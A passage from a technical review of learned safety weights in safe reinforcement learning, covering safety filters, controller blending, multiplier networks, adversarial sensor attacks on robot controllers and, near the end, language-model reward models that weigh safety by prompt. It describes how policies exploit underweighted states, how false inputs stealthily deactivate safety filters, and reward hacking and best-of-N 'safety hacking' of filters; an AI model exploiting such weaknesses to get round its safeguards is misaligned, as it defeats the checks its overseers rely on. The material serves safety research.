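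Suppose a drone is 10 metres from a wall and α is 0.5, so it may approach at 5 m/s. If the uncertain part of the wind could push it towards the wall at up to 2 m/s, it may approach at only 3 m/s. As the network learns the wind, this 2 m/s bound shrinks and the drone may approach faster.

A poor network therefore makes this filter more cautious, which is possible because a drone can measure the error in its model of motion within a fraction of a second. In the physical test, a 38-gram drone flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. The software updated the network twice a second and the error bound ten times a second, while the filter ran at 100 steps a second. An excessive decay parameter takes much longer to detect, because it may cause no visible problem until the filter has no commands left to choose from.

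Pan and colleagues' guarantee holds with a chosen probability and assumes that the dynamics change smoothly. A sudden gust could cause an error larger than a bound computed from earlier errors. A wide bound can also make the condition impossible to satisfy, just as a badly chosen α can.

### Blending two controllers

If engineers have a trustworthy backup controller, they can switch to it whenever the main controller gets into trouble, an arrangement known as the Simplex architecture. Abrupt switching can cause problems, such as a jolt for passengers, so some designs mix the two controllers' commands in learned proportions.

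Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, blended two controllers on a remote-controlled car at one-tenth scale. One was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other detected the lane markings with conventional image processing and steered straight ahead, fully left or fully right. Reinforcement learning adjusted each controller's share of the steering in steps of 5 percentage points and also adjusted the car's speed. The reward was the speed multiplied by 1 if both lane markings were visible, by 0.5 if only one was, and by −9 if neither was.

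The blend left the track 60% less often than the neural network alone. At 0.65 m/s, the highest speed tested, it left the track three times in ten laps. The lane-detecting controller's share of the blend was about 5% on straights and 20% on bends. A fixed share of 20%, found by trial and error, also did better than either controller alone at low speeds.

These results are less informative about safety than they may seem, because the backup wasn't reliable. On bends at 0.65 m/s, the backup left the track 10 times and the neural network 8 times, so giving the backup a larger share of control would not necessarily have made the car safer at that speed. The reward also came from the lane detector that steered the backup. This detector classified about 90% of test images correctly, and if it misread one, both the backup's steering and the reward could be wrong. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend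 the method only for limits that a system may break with a penalty.

Training also left gaps in the learned shares, reaching only 12 of the 33 combinations of the two controllers' steering commands that the researchers tabulated. The tracks had no sharp left turns, so most combinations in which the backup steered left were missing. When the car entered a state it hadn't explored, it sometimes chose a wrong action and left the track. Five training runs of 1,000 steps solved this on the small tracks, but larger systems have far more states to cover.

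### A learned share with a fixed handover

The method of Cao and colleagues, AutoSafe, gives the network less freedom. The safe controller comes from a mathematical model of the system, along with a region in which it can keep the system safe. A monitor measures how much safety margin m is left, from 1 well inside the region to 0 at a threshold the designer sets. The safe controller's share is

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

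The network outputs only the sharpness p, between 1 and 25, for each state. A higher p keeps the safe controller's share low for longer.

| Margin left | Share at p = 1 | Share at p = 5 | Share at p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 36% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 60% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network learns p together with the policy. The training objective consists of return and a bonus for varied actions, with no separate term for safety violations. Both terms can favour a high p, the bonus because a larger share for the safe controller makes actions less varied.

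Cao and colleagues tested the effect on return with a pole balanced on a cart. The safe controller always steers the cart to the centre of its track, while the task was to hold it at the centre, 0.1 metres away or 0.2 metres away. The further the target was from the centre, the more the safe controller reduced return and the higher the learned p became, which gave the safe controller a smaller share in the same state. The danger in that state was no lower, so the smaller share reflects only the greater loss of return.

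The car example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, its learned policy never brakes and its safe controller always brakes at 5 m/s². The margin falls steadily from 1 at 120 metres from the obstacle to 0 at 40 metres. On a dry road the car stops in time whatever p is, because the handover at 40 metres is enough by itself. If braking reduces return, training on dry roads will push p towards 25. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it still stops in time if p is 5. If p is 25, it is travelling at 19 m/s when the safe controller takes over, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

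In the main experiments, AutoSafe had no violations in any of four simulated tasks. But the drone and four-legged robot tasks used a threshold of 0.5, which hands over control well inside the safe region. A separate test varied the threshold. The violations are averages over five training runs.

| Handover threshold | Drone: return | Violations | Four-legged robot: return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
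| 0 (edge of the region) | 498 | 1.0 | 3,485 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 564 | 0.2 | 2,550 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 694 | 0 | 1,479 | 0 |

The network could adjust p in every row, but violations disappeared only when the designers moved the handover further inside the region. A handover at the edge probably leaves no room for errors in the model or for the delay between control steps. Moving it inward reduced the four-legged robot's return by about 40% but increased the drone's.

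Blending before the handover seems to help. With the threshold at 0, a version that switched controllers without blending averaged 54 violations with the drone, although this varied a lot between runs, and 1.4 with the four-legged robot. However, p may not need to be learned, since two preset schedules for raising it during training performed about as well on every task except the drone.

Cao and colleagues also tested an older method, AdaLam, which learns the share purely to improve performance and has no forced handover. It had no violations on the blood-sugar task but averaged 40 with the cart, 961 with the four-legged robot and about 47,000 with the drone. Violations rose sharply as the safe controller's share fell. The two methods differ in other ways, so the handover may not explain the whole difference in violations. But AutoSafe also learns to rely less on its safe controller when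 that controller lowers return, and at the threshold its network no longer affects the share.

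## Why the weight can be too low in rarely seen states

A weighting network learns mostly from ordinary situations, because a system that works well spends little time near danger. Training has therefore corrected its output least in some of the states where a low weight would do the most harm. An outer loop with the wrong objective can drive the weight to zero no matter how much data it has, but even with the right objective, the weight can end up too low in at least five ways.

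### Rare states get small updates

Ma and colleagues train their multiplier network on random batches of stored states. Suppose for now that every state had a separate multiplier, so that correcting one did not move the others. Each update averages over the batch, so a state that makes up a share p of the samples sees its multiplier rise by, on average,

step size × p × violation

With a step size of 0.01 and a constant violation of 0.5, the multiplier starts at zero and grows as follows.

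| Share of samples | Multiplier after 10,000 updates | Updates needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005 | 10 million |

Larger batches make the updates less noisy but don't speed up learning in rare states. With batches of 256, a state that makes up 1 in 100,000 samples appears in about one batch in 390 and then counts for 1/256 of the update, so its average share of an update is still 1 in 100,000. The regression step in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* has the same weakness, because it also averages its error over stored states.

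A rarely seen state's multiplier can be too low because training usually stops after a fixed number of steps, which may be before the multiplier has finished rising. The correct multiplier is the same as if the state were common, but training takes 1,000 times as long to reach it when the state makes up 1 in 100,000 of the states seen as when it makes up 1 in 100. The theorem by Ma and colleagues that averaging over starting states leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't rule this out, because it describes the optimum, where every multiplier has finished rising.

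The theorem also averages over starting states, while the algorithm samples from a memory of what the robot has done. A good policy avoids hazards, so hazardous states become a smaller share of that memory as the policy improves. For example, in *Trial without Error* (2017), a reinforcement-learning agent played Pong while a person blocked any move that counted as a catastrophe. About one observation in 166 was a catastrophe at first, but only about one in 100,000 was once the agent had learned to avoid them. In the calculation above, that change would cut the multiplier's rise over 10,000 updates from 0.3 to 0.0005.

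The policy's own updates from a rare state shrink in the same proportion, because the reward and penalty there both contribute little to the average. Even a correct weight would therefore have had little effect on what the policy does in that state.

A multiplier network uses the same parameters for every state, so a rare state's multiplier depends mostly on updates from states that resemble it. This helps when the resemblance is relevant to safety. For example, a car that has learned to be careful at 30 m/s will probably be careful at 31 m/s. But the multiplier can be too low when a rare hazard looks like something harmless, as black ice looks like a wet patch. None of the multiplier-network studies described here compares the learned weight with how often training visited each state, so the size of the effect in a real network is unknown.

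### Drift towards an average answer

In a state unlike anything in the training data, the output depends on how the network extrapolates. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a common pattern in how networks do this. The researchers trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data, such as noisy photographs, sketches, and skin images from patients in another country. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set.

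The outputs moved closer to a single constant answer as the inputs became less familiar. This was roughly the answer that would give the lowest average loss if the network had to ignore its input. For squared error, that answer is the mean of the training labels.

Kang and colleagues also studied why this happens. The layers of a trained network respond strongly to patterns typical of the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds. In the networks they examined, those constants alone produced an output close to the best constant answer. A proof for simplified deep networks supports the claim that the signal shrinks.

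Defaulting to the average safety weight can be dangerous. Suppose a network learns weights by squared error, and that 95% of its training states need a weight of zero while 5% need 0.125, the weight that stops the car from 20 m/s in 40 metres. The mean is 0.00625. With that weight, the car stops only for obstacles at least 179 metres away. If an obstacle is 50 metres away, the car barely brakes and hits it at about 19 m/s.

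It is unclear how far this pattern applies to actual weighting networks. The experiments used high-dimensional inputs and fixed labels, whereas many robots take in a few dozen numbers and the targets for their multipliers change throughout training. Kang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. They also report two exceptions to the pattern. Images altered to fool a digit classifier pushed its outputs further from the average. Speckled noise did the same to a network that estimates people's ages, which gave higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

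The drift can be useful if the average answer is cautious. In another experiment, a model earned 1 point for naming the right class of an image, lost 4 for naming a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. One version predicted each option's score and chose the option with the highest. As the images became noisier, its predictions drifted toward the average scores, which with ten classes are −3.5 for naming any given class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained and scored much worse on unfamiliar images.

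A weighting network could use the same method by predicting the outcome of each candidate weight instead of the weight itself. Suppose a high weight always scores 0. A low weight scores 1 in ordinary states, but 1 state in 100 leads to a crash that loses 1,000 points. The low weight's average score is then about −9, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average picks the high weight. If a crash loses only 50 points, the low weight averages about +0.5, and the network picks it. How cautious the default is therefore depends on the crash penalty. Relabelling the weight, for example as "permitted aggressiveness", changes nothing under squared error, because the average aggressiveness corresponds to the same average weight.

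### Forgetting a hazard that the policy avoids

States can also become rare during training. Once a policy learns to avoid a hazard, it stops producing data about it. Later updates then change the shared parameters without new data about the hazard to preserve what was learned.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a deliberately simple game. A player on a slope moves left or right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and falls off if it goes past either edge. The solution is to climb and turn back before the edge. A deep Q-network, which predicts the total future reward of each action, quickly learned to do this, but with further training it ended up always moving right and fell off. Keeping every past experience in memory only delays the problem, because states that the policy no longer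 visits make up an ever smaller share of the data.

*Trial without Error* separates forgetting from random exploration. The researchers counted how often the Pong agent still attempted a catastrophic move after it had mastered the game.

| How the agent picks moves | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its learned probabilities | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
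| Always the most probable move | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued, but switching off learning did. During learning, the probability that the agent's network assigned to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The timing of the switch-off therefore matters, because if the network has just forgotten a hazard, freezing it prevents it from relearning that hazard.

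These experiments concern policies and reward predictions, but penalties should be vulnerable for the same reason. The ALaM paper warns of this but has no experiment that isolates it. The problem could occur in its setup, where the memory holds two million steps and training lasts four million. By the end of training, the memory has no examples of a hazard that the policy last met in the first half.

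During training, a forgotten penalty tends to return, because the policy drifts towards the hazard and causes violations, which raise the weight again. Lipton and colleagues point out that outside a simulator, a self-driving car would have to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to keep learning to avoid them. After training, a faded penalty does the most damage in a system that reads the weight at runtime, because a policy that needed the weight only in training may still avoid the hazard.

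### Cost critics that predict too little cost

A multiplier network learns from a cost critic's predictions, which tend to be too low. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces this bias to the way the policy looks for actions with a low predicted cost when the penalty is active. This search favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated, as well as actions that are safe.

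Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and the critic's prediction for each is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The predictions are right on average, but the lower of the two is 0.5 three times out of four. Choosing the action with the lower prediction therefore gives an average predicted cost of 0.75, or 0.5 if the errors are twice as large. Critics usually make larger errors where they have little data, so this underestimate should be largest in rarely seen states.

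The bias can also build up, because a critic learns the cost of one state partly from its own prediction for the next. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of −0.01 at every step can add up to −1 over a long run.

A cost critic has to predict the right amount, whereas a reward critic with large errors can still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. The amount matters because dual ascent compares the cost critic's prediction with a fixed limit. If the limit is 10, the true cost is 10.5 and the prediction is 9.5, the multiplier falls by exactly as much as it should have risen. Sampling that state more often for the multiplier's updates would only make the multiplier fall faster.

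Measurements show the bias clearly. Wu and colleagues compared a standard method's predictions with the average cost over 100 test episodes, and found that the method severely underestimated cost and often violated the limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues found consistent underestimation in two other well-known methods, using 1,000 episodes for each comparison (*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, 2025). Li, Kooij and Spaan still named the problem as one of two main obstacles to safe learning from stored data (*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, 2026). These averages don't show how large the bias is in rare states.

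The remedies all raise the predicted cost, but they differ in where they raise it. Wu and colleagues train several critics from different starting points and use their mean prediction plus a multiple of their standard deviation. This adds the most where the critics disagree, which is often where data are scarce, but it adds nothing if they all make the same mistake. It also rules out some safe policies. Li and colleagues have each critic predict a range of possible costs, pool the predictions and discard the lowest. They warn that their method still fails to control risk during data collection if the critics have too little data to be reliable, especially early in training.

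Gao and colleagues store unsafe states in a memory and add an extra cost to any state that resembles them. Their method had far fewer violations than the standard ones, and its predictions ended up close to the true cost. Adding the same constant to every state worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so it matters where the extra cost is added. However, the memory holds only the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy encountered, so a hazard that the policy has avoided for a while is no longer in it. The proof of convergence assumes that training samples every combination of state and action infinitely often, which excludes rare states.

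### Situations that the network cannot tell apart

The network gives the same weight to any two situations that produce the same sensor readings, no matter how much data it was trained on. The training rule determines that weight.

For example, a car might be travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 60 metres ahead. On a wet road, the brakes deliver only 80% of the commanded deceleration, and the car has no sensor for wetness. The smallest sufficient weight is about 0.056 on a dry road and 0.087 on a wet one. If 1 road in 100 is wet and the network is trained to predict these weights with a squared-error loss, it outputs their average, which is barely above 0.056. On the wet road, the car then hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

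Dual ascent with a limit of zero keeps raising the multiplier until the car stops on both dry and wet roads, because wet roads still cause violations after the weight reaches 0.056 and dry roads no longer do. The resulting policy is safe but somewhat too cautious on dry roads. Training reaches it slowly because only one sample in 100 pushes the multiplier up.

A small tolerance can remove this protection. The experiments in the ALaM paper allow a discounted count of up to 0.1 future violations in each state. Although this limit is set for each state, it applies to the average over all situations that the sensors can't distinguish. If 1 in 100 of those situations leads to a single violation, the average count is at most 0.01, which is well below the limit. The multiplier therefore falls towards zero, and every dangerous case may end in a violation.

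The update rules imply that the weight can be too low in rarely seen states, but none of the studies described here tests this directly. The car needs another sensor, a memory of how it braked last time, or a runtime limit that keeps the weight from falling too far, because more data or a larger network won't fix the problem.

### When the error goes the other way

Rare states sometimes get enough weight, or too much. In the ALaM heatmaps, the older network gave too much weight at rare speeds, while the newer one performed well. A rare safe state next to a common hazard is also likely to get too much weight, because the network uses the same parameters for both.

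Cost critics can also be too cautious. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) studies a critic that labels each action safe or unsafe. Under its training rule, an action is unsafe if the current state is a failure or if every action available in the next state is unsafe. A critic that labels every action unsafe satisfies this rule, so no amount of recorded experience can correct it. The researchers prevented this collapse in their experiments by adding examples of states they knew to be safe. A critic that labels every action safe breaks the rule only where the data contain a failure, so when few failures are recorded, little in the data corrects a critic that is too optimistic.

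Scarce data make the weight unreliable, and whether it is too high or too low depends on the network's default. Several common features of training push that default down. Most training states are safe, many multipliers start near zero, and policy optimization favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. In a rare hazard, the weight is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though this is inferred from how training works rather than measured.

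### Remedies during training

One remedy is to train the network on dangerous states more often than they occur. In principle, this works for a multiplier network, because each state's multiplier stops rising once that state satisfies its safety limit, however often training samples it. Raising a state's share of the training samples from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 makes its multiplier rise 1,000 times as fast towards the same value.

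Lipton and colleagues did this with a separate network that predicts whether a catastrophe is close and adds a penalty if so. Half of its training examples come from a permanent store of danger states and half from a store of safe ones. With this penalty, the player on the slope stopped falling within 14 runs. In the video game Asteroids, the agent had fewer catastrophes and a higher score, while in the video game Seaquest it had a higher score but about as many catastrophes. Replaying catastrophes more often to the original network did not improve it.

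One likely reason is that the network learns little from the moment of the crash, when it is too late to act. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Lipton and colleagues first marked only the last five moves before a fall as dangerous. Some runs then went well and others had many falls, because the pole can no longer be saved five moves before a fall. They settled on 20 moves. For the car, this means collecting extra examples with the obstacle 50 or 60 metres away, where braking can still prevent a collision, rather than 39 metres away, where it can't.

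Training on equal numbers of danger states and safe states also inflates the predicted risk. If 1 state in 1,000 is a danger state, but half the training examples are, a state with a true risk of 1% gets a predicted risk of about 91%. That may be acceptable for a penalty, since it errs towards caution, but the output isn't reliable as a probability.

Oversampling outcomes is riskier than oversampling states. *Replay For Safety* (2021) points out that choosing which experiences to replay changes how often each reward and next state appears in training, and uses this deliberately to steer the learner towards a safe policy. If an action leads to a crash 1 time in 100 and training replays crashes ten times as often as other outcomes, crashes make up about 9% of the replayed outcomes for that action. The replay rate then acts as a second safety weight that someone has to choose. Oversampling states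 without changing how often each outcome follows an action avoids this.

Other attempts give modest support. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) keeps safe and unsafe experiences in separate memories and oversamples the unsafe ones because they are rare. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), an agent still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, so the researchers began some episodes from starting points that had led to crashes. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve, so any reward it gained by avoiding crashes was no larger than the reward it lost by being more cautious.

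All of these methods need some initial examples of danger, which are quickest to collect early in training. In *Trial without Error*, a person needed about four hours to label 120 catastrophes while the Pong agent was still causing them often. If catastrophes had occurred only once in 100,000 observations, labeling that many would have taken 110 days. Examples of a hazard that never occurs in training have to come from another source, such as a simulator or accident records.

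Starting with a high weight can protect rarely seen states without changing the training data. If each state has its own multiplier, which starts at 20 and falls only where the policy meets the safety constraint with room to spare, a state that training never reaches keeps a weight near 20. But a network shares parameters across states, so updates that lower the weight in common safe states also lower it in rare ones, and the protection fades as training continues.

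The evidence on high starting weights is mixed. In Seo's tests, starting the weight near 20 lowered the final costs in one task and made training unstable in another. Lipton and colleagues found that training with large penalties was more stable when they phased the penalties in from zero, which they did in all their experiments. Both findings can hold, because a high starting weight can improve safety while making training less stable. Neither study checked the weight in rare states. Anyone who tries a high starting weight should record the weight in a fixed set of rare, dangerous states throughout training, since the average would hardly change if the weight collapsed in those few states.

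## How a policy or an attacker can exploit a weight that is too low

Optimising for high scores steers a system towards states where the safety weight is too low, because breaking a rule lowers the score least there. If the system met states at random instead, errors in its weighting network would do limited harm, because weights that are too high would roughly offset weights that are too low.

Suppose a delivery van can take any of ten equally long and equally dangerous routes. On each route, its policy picks the speed v that maximises 2v − wv², where 2v is the value of arriving early, v² is the risk and w is the safety weight. The correct weight is 1 on every route, which gives a speed of 1. The network instead outputs weights of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.

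The best speed on a route is 1/w, and the score at that speed is also 1/w. The policy therefore picks the route with the lowest weight, 0.7, and drives 43% too fast, at about twice the correct risk. A van that picked its route at random and then set its speed the same way would take only 10% too much risk on average. Statisticians call this selection effect the optimiser's curse, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting.

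More options make the problem worse. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten weights is on average 1.5 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of 1,000 is 3.2 too low. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the error as about √(2 ln N) standard deviations for large numbers of options N. An error shared by every route doesn't affect which route the van takes, but it still affects the speed.

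The optimiser also tends to pick the options least familiar to the network. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on nine familiar routes and 0.3 on one unfamiliar route. The unfamiliar route then has the lowest weight about 40% of the time, and in those cases its weight averages about 0.71. Larger errors in rarely seen states therefore matter more than the rarity of those states suggests.

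If the safety weight is too low in some state, violations there during training can raise it again, as they do for a forgotten hazard. This correction fails if the weighting network is no longer learning or if its cost critic doesn't detect the violations.

### Evidence from learned costs

Gao and colleagues argue that underestimated costs make dangerous states look safe, so the policy explores them for their reward. Their experiments show underestimation and frequent violations in the same training runs, but not whether the policy most often visited the states with the largest errors.

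Planners provide more direct evidence, although the learned cost here measures distance from a goal, not danger. Jia and colleagues studied planners that sample hundreds of plans, keep those with the lowest predicted cost, and sample again near them. With one of the models, the plan with the lowest predicted cost failed on 68 of 112 short robot-arm tasks. In every failure, the plan's real cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. The cost formula itself was sound, since it gave a successful plan a lower cost than a failed one 94% of the time when applied to real outcomes. When applied to the model's predictions, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

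A search four times as large found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, but the number of successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. On new tasks, the researchers also used each model to choose among 30 recorded plans. The chosen plans solved 84 of 168 tasks with one model and 87 with the other, while averaging the 30 plans solved 127. On a block-pushing benchmark where the predictions were more accurate, however, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. More optimisation is therefore harmful only when the prediction errors are large compared with the real differences between plans.

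Errors in a learned safety measure can also make a planner too cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that had to avoid an obstacle and stay inside a square. Errors in the estimated distances to these limits made the planner overcautious, whereas a wrong model of its speed led to violations in three of five runs. One likely reason for the overcaution is that a plan has to look safe at every step, so noise at any step can rule out a safe plan.

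A safety filter with few errors can still fail when a system searches over many candidates. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) simulated a filter that accepts 40% of candidates, of which one in 40 is unsafe. The system then outputs the accepted candidate with the highest learned reward, which is much noisier for unsafe candidates. The share of accepted outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with a single candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Picking at random among the accepted candidates kept the share near 2.3%.

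The effect was much smaller with a real language model and adversarial prompts. Drawing 256 answers instead of one raised the unsafe share from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model, but lowered it to 6.8% with another. Both cases used the same filter and answers, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the unsafe answers that passed the filter.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even a slightly wrong weight can reverse the ranking of two policies, not just blur the difference between them. If reward minus penalty is calculated once with the right weights and once with wrong ones, the two scores rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless the scores are equivalent or one of them is trivial. The theorem assumes that policies can vary slightly in every direction. It doesn't show that training will find the worse policy, or how much worse it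 would be.

Much of the other evidence concerns only learned reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes policies that exaggerate superficial features of text or images because these earn high scores. This supports the general mechanism, but a low safety weight benefits a policy only where breaking a rule would also bring more reward. None of the studies described here trains a policy against a fixed weighting network and counts how often the policy visits underweighted states.

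### When the input is wrong

A weighting network can also output too low a weight because its input is false. In the car example, an obstacle 50 metres ahead requires a weight of 0.08 at 20 m/s. If a faulty sensor reports 80 metres to the weighting network, the weight drops to 0.031. The controller then brakes at only 1.6 m/s², even if it has the correct distance, and the car hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s.

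*Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) demonstrates a similar weakness on an inverted pendulum. False measurements made a safety filter overestimate how safe the system was, so it let through dangerous commands from an unaltered controller.

Experiments on safe reinforcement learning disturb the policy's input rather than a weighting network's. Most of the methods tested use a single multiplier, and only during training. The experiments therefore show how sensitive a trained network can be, but not how far a weighting network's output would fall.

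In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked policies for simulated robots that had to run fast or circle without breaking limits on speed or position. The attacks could change each input number by at most a fixed amount. The table gives the highest average cost under three kinds of attack, for ordinary policies and for policies trained under attacks that maximise reward.

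| Task | Largest change to an input | Cost, no attack | Cost, attacked | Cost, attacked, after adversarial training | Loss of reward from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.05 | 0.2 | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, running | 0.025 | 0 | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 0.025 | 1.3 | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circling | 0.05 | 1.3 | 89 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone, circling | 0.025 | 4.6 | 29 | 6.8 | 49% |
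| Four-legged robot, circling | 0.025 | 4.5 | 81 | 5.7 | 34% |

The last column compares rewards without an attack. Adversarial training greatly reduced the cost in every task, but the researchers used the same size of disturbance in training and testing.

Attacks meant to increase the policy's reward were often as harmful as attacks meant to increase its cost. Liu and colleagues explain that any policy with a higher reward than the best safe policy must be unsafe, since otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy. In the car's running task, the attack raised reward from 561 to 625, so someone monitoring only reward would have seen no sign of a problem.

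The extra cost from disturbing one state has a proven upper bound, which is proportional to the size of the disturbance and to how sharply the policy reacts to its input. The bound also falls as the chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step falls, so keeping some distance from unsafe states limits the damage.

### How far adversarial training helps

Later work shows that protection against one attack may not carry over to another. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, assumed an attacker who can disturb the sensor data but cannot see inside the controller. The attacker has only 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a similar environment to practise in. Changes of up to 0.2 raised the average cost in the car's running task from 0.1 to 257. In a driving simulator, changes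 of up to 0.007 raised it from 0.01 to 12, while reward fell by only about 4%.

They then attacked the defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released, changing the policies' inputs by up to 0.1. Adversarial training lowered the cost in the car's circling task only from 97 to between 65 and 72. In the drone's running task, it raised the cost from 66 to between 108 and 259. Training the policy to respond similarly to disturbed and undisturbed inputs worked better. The best version of this defence cut the two costs to 0.8 and 0, though this kind of training roughly halved the drone's reward when there was no attack.

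Liu and colleagues had ranked the two defences in the opposite order. The larger disturbance and the different attack may explain the disagreement. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained policy for each defence in each task.

They also attacked a small physical robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of five runs with random disturbances of the same maximum size and none of 20 undisturbed runs. But in simulation, random changes of up to 0.1 raised the cost of the drone's running task from 0 to 129, so an ordinary sensor fault can make a trained policy unsafe.

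Disturbances that build up over time are another difficulty. When *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) let the permitted change from one step to the next grow during an episode, the cost for a simulated ball that has to run between boundaries rose from 4.6 to 242. It was 29 with earlier adversarial training and 1.6 with the paper's new method, which estimates the worst cost the policy could incur under disturbance. But under an attack that maximised cost directly, the new method had a higher cost than the earlier training in all four tasks (6.6 against 4.6 for the ball).

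*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a driving policy against coordinated attacks over several steps and reports a success rate at least 27.9% higher than that of earlier methods.

The choice of safety weight can undermine adversarial training. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) points out that the disturbance that most reduces reward may differ from the one that most harms safety. A training adversary that worsens a single weighted sum of reward and safety can therefore miss the disturbance most harmful to safety. If the safety weight is too low, training will mostly expose the policy to disturbances that reduce its reward.

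### One error that misleads both networks

A weighting network can compensate for a policy's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake. If the dark patch 50 metres ahead of the car in the earlier example is an obstacle, a policy that classifies it correctly estimates a 100% chance of collision, and one that classifies it as a shadow estimates 1%. The weighting network outputs a weight of 8 if it detects possible danger and 0.125 if the road looks routine.

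| | Weight of 8 | Weight of 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy recognises the obstacle | stops | stops |
| Policy sees a probable shadow | stops | hits at almost 20 m/s |

Either network alone can prevent the crash. If each is wrong once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong at the same time once in a million cases. But if every error comes from a camera they share, both are wrong once in 1,000.

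The policy and the network that sets the safety weight often share inputs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023), the policy, the safety critic and the multiplier network all take in the same state. A sensor fault after training can affect only the policy in that system, but it would affect both the policy and the multiplier network in a system that reads the weight at runtime.

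The multiplier and the predicted cost can share an error even when they don't share a sensor. In Feasible Actor-Critic, for example, both depend on the same cost critic. If the critic's error halves the predicted cost and eventually halves the multiplier too, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be.

If the policy and the weighting network share features, an attack on those features can mislead both. The physical robot's policy took in 128 numbers from a compressed camera image, plus speed and turning rate, and the attack altered these numbers. A weighting network that used the same compressed image would have received the same false data, however carefully it was trained.

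Training two networks separately may not make their errors independent either. Fan and colleagues used recordings of one controller to prepare attacks on another that had been trained separately for the same task. Across 11 such pairs, the typical damage was about the same as when the recordings came from the attacked controller itself. A weighting network with its own sensor would still avoid faults in the policy's sensor, but engineers would have to test both networks on the same disturbances to find out how often they fail together.

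## Language models whose safeguards depend on a learned judgement of risk

A chatbot also has to balance safety against usefulness. A question about nerve agents calls for far more caution than an algebra question, which needs almost none. Developers of language models use trained networks at two stages to judge how much caution is needed. During training, a network can set how much safety counts in the score that shapes the model's behaviour. At runtime, a network can decide whether a request gets a stricter check or goes to a different model.

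### Reward models that weigh safety by prompt

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score hides how much safety contributed to it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore built a reward model, ArmoRM, that rates each answer on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, honesty and safety. A gating network then combines the ratings into a weighted sum:

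R(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and each r is a rating, corrected so that long answers don't score higher just for their length. The weights g depend only on the prompt, can't be negative and add up to 1. Safety is meant to get a large weight for prompts that easily lead to unsafe answers and a small one for maths problems.

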